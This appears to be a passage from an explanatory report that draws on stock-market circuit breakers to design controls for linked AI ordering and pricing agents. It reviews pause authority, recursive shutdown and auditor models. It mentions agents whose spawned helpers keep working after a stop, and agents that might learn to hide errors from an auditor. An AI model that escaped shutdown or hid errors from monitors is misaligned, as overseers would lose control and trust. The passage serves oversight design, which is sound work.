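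The practical arrangements for market halts carry over better to linked AI systems. As each halt approached in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators, and kept it open until all trading had resumed. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the same index, had no automatic link and stopped trading by hand when it heard the news on the call. This took about a minute, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in that time. A retailer that suspends one system automatically and another by telephone will have a similar delay between the two.

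The Chicago exchange later agreed to a form of staged restart, reopening its index futures five minutes before share trading resumes so that their prices can guide the larger market. The working group also recommended that major trading firms take part in at least one test a year, in which they receive the halt and restart messages and then send orders as usual. A retailer could run the same kind of drill on a quiet day.

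### Proposals for AI agents

Recent proposals apply circuit breakers to AI agents, but no published study has tested them on linked ordering and pricing systems. The closest measured results come from supply-chain simulations by Long and colleagues, in which budget caps limited the agents' orders but did not suspend the agents.

For agents inside one organisation, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to tools, undo planned actions or switch to manual operation. It also covers cases where an agent has started other agents that keep working after it stops, a problem that rarely arises with ordinary software circuit breakers. If the retailer suspends its pricing agent, a helper that the agent created could go on changing prices.

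The study's remedy is recursive shutdown, in which stopping an agent also stops every agent it has started. Time limits on each agent and caps on the number of agents and the resources they use are a backup if the stop signal fails. The study reports no tests of these controls on feedback loops.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers, so far untested, for a controlled economy in which many agents trade with each other. Possible triggers include a sudden increase in transactions or one group taking control of an unusual share of resources. The first response could be to raise transaction costs or limit how often certain agents may act, and the last would be to pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

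The tiers would suit a retailer, because slowing a few price changes costs much less than stopping all orders. But a trigger based on the number of transactions would miss the chair loop, in which each system makes one ordinary decision a week.

*AgentForesight* (2026) presents an auditor model trained to check a group of agents' work after every step and either let the run continue or raise an alarm. The aim is to stop the run when a decisive error first becomes visible. The model is intended for uses such as coding, mathematics and web tasks. The paper warns that agents might learn to hide errors from the auditor, and recommends combining it with later audits and records of where information came from. The chair loop has no decisive error, so the retailer would need an auditor that also tracks stock over several weeks.

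*Looking Forward* (2025) lists the containment of cascading failures in agent systems as an open research problem and calls for redundancy that isolates faults. For a retailer, this could mean a second way to place orders that does not depend on the same model or stock table. A company could test such a fallback and the breaker that activates it in a closed-loop simulation before using them for real orders. It should measure how much the breaker reduces the swings and how often it interrupts a justified response to demand.
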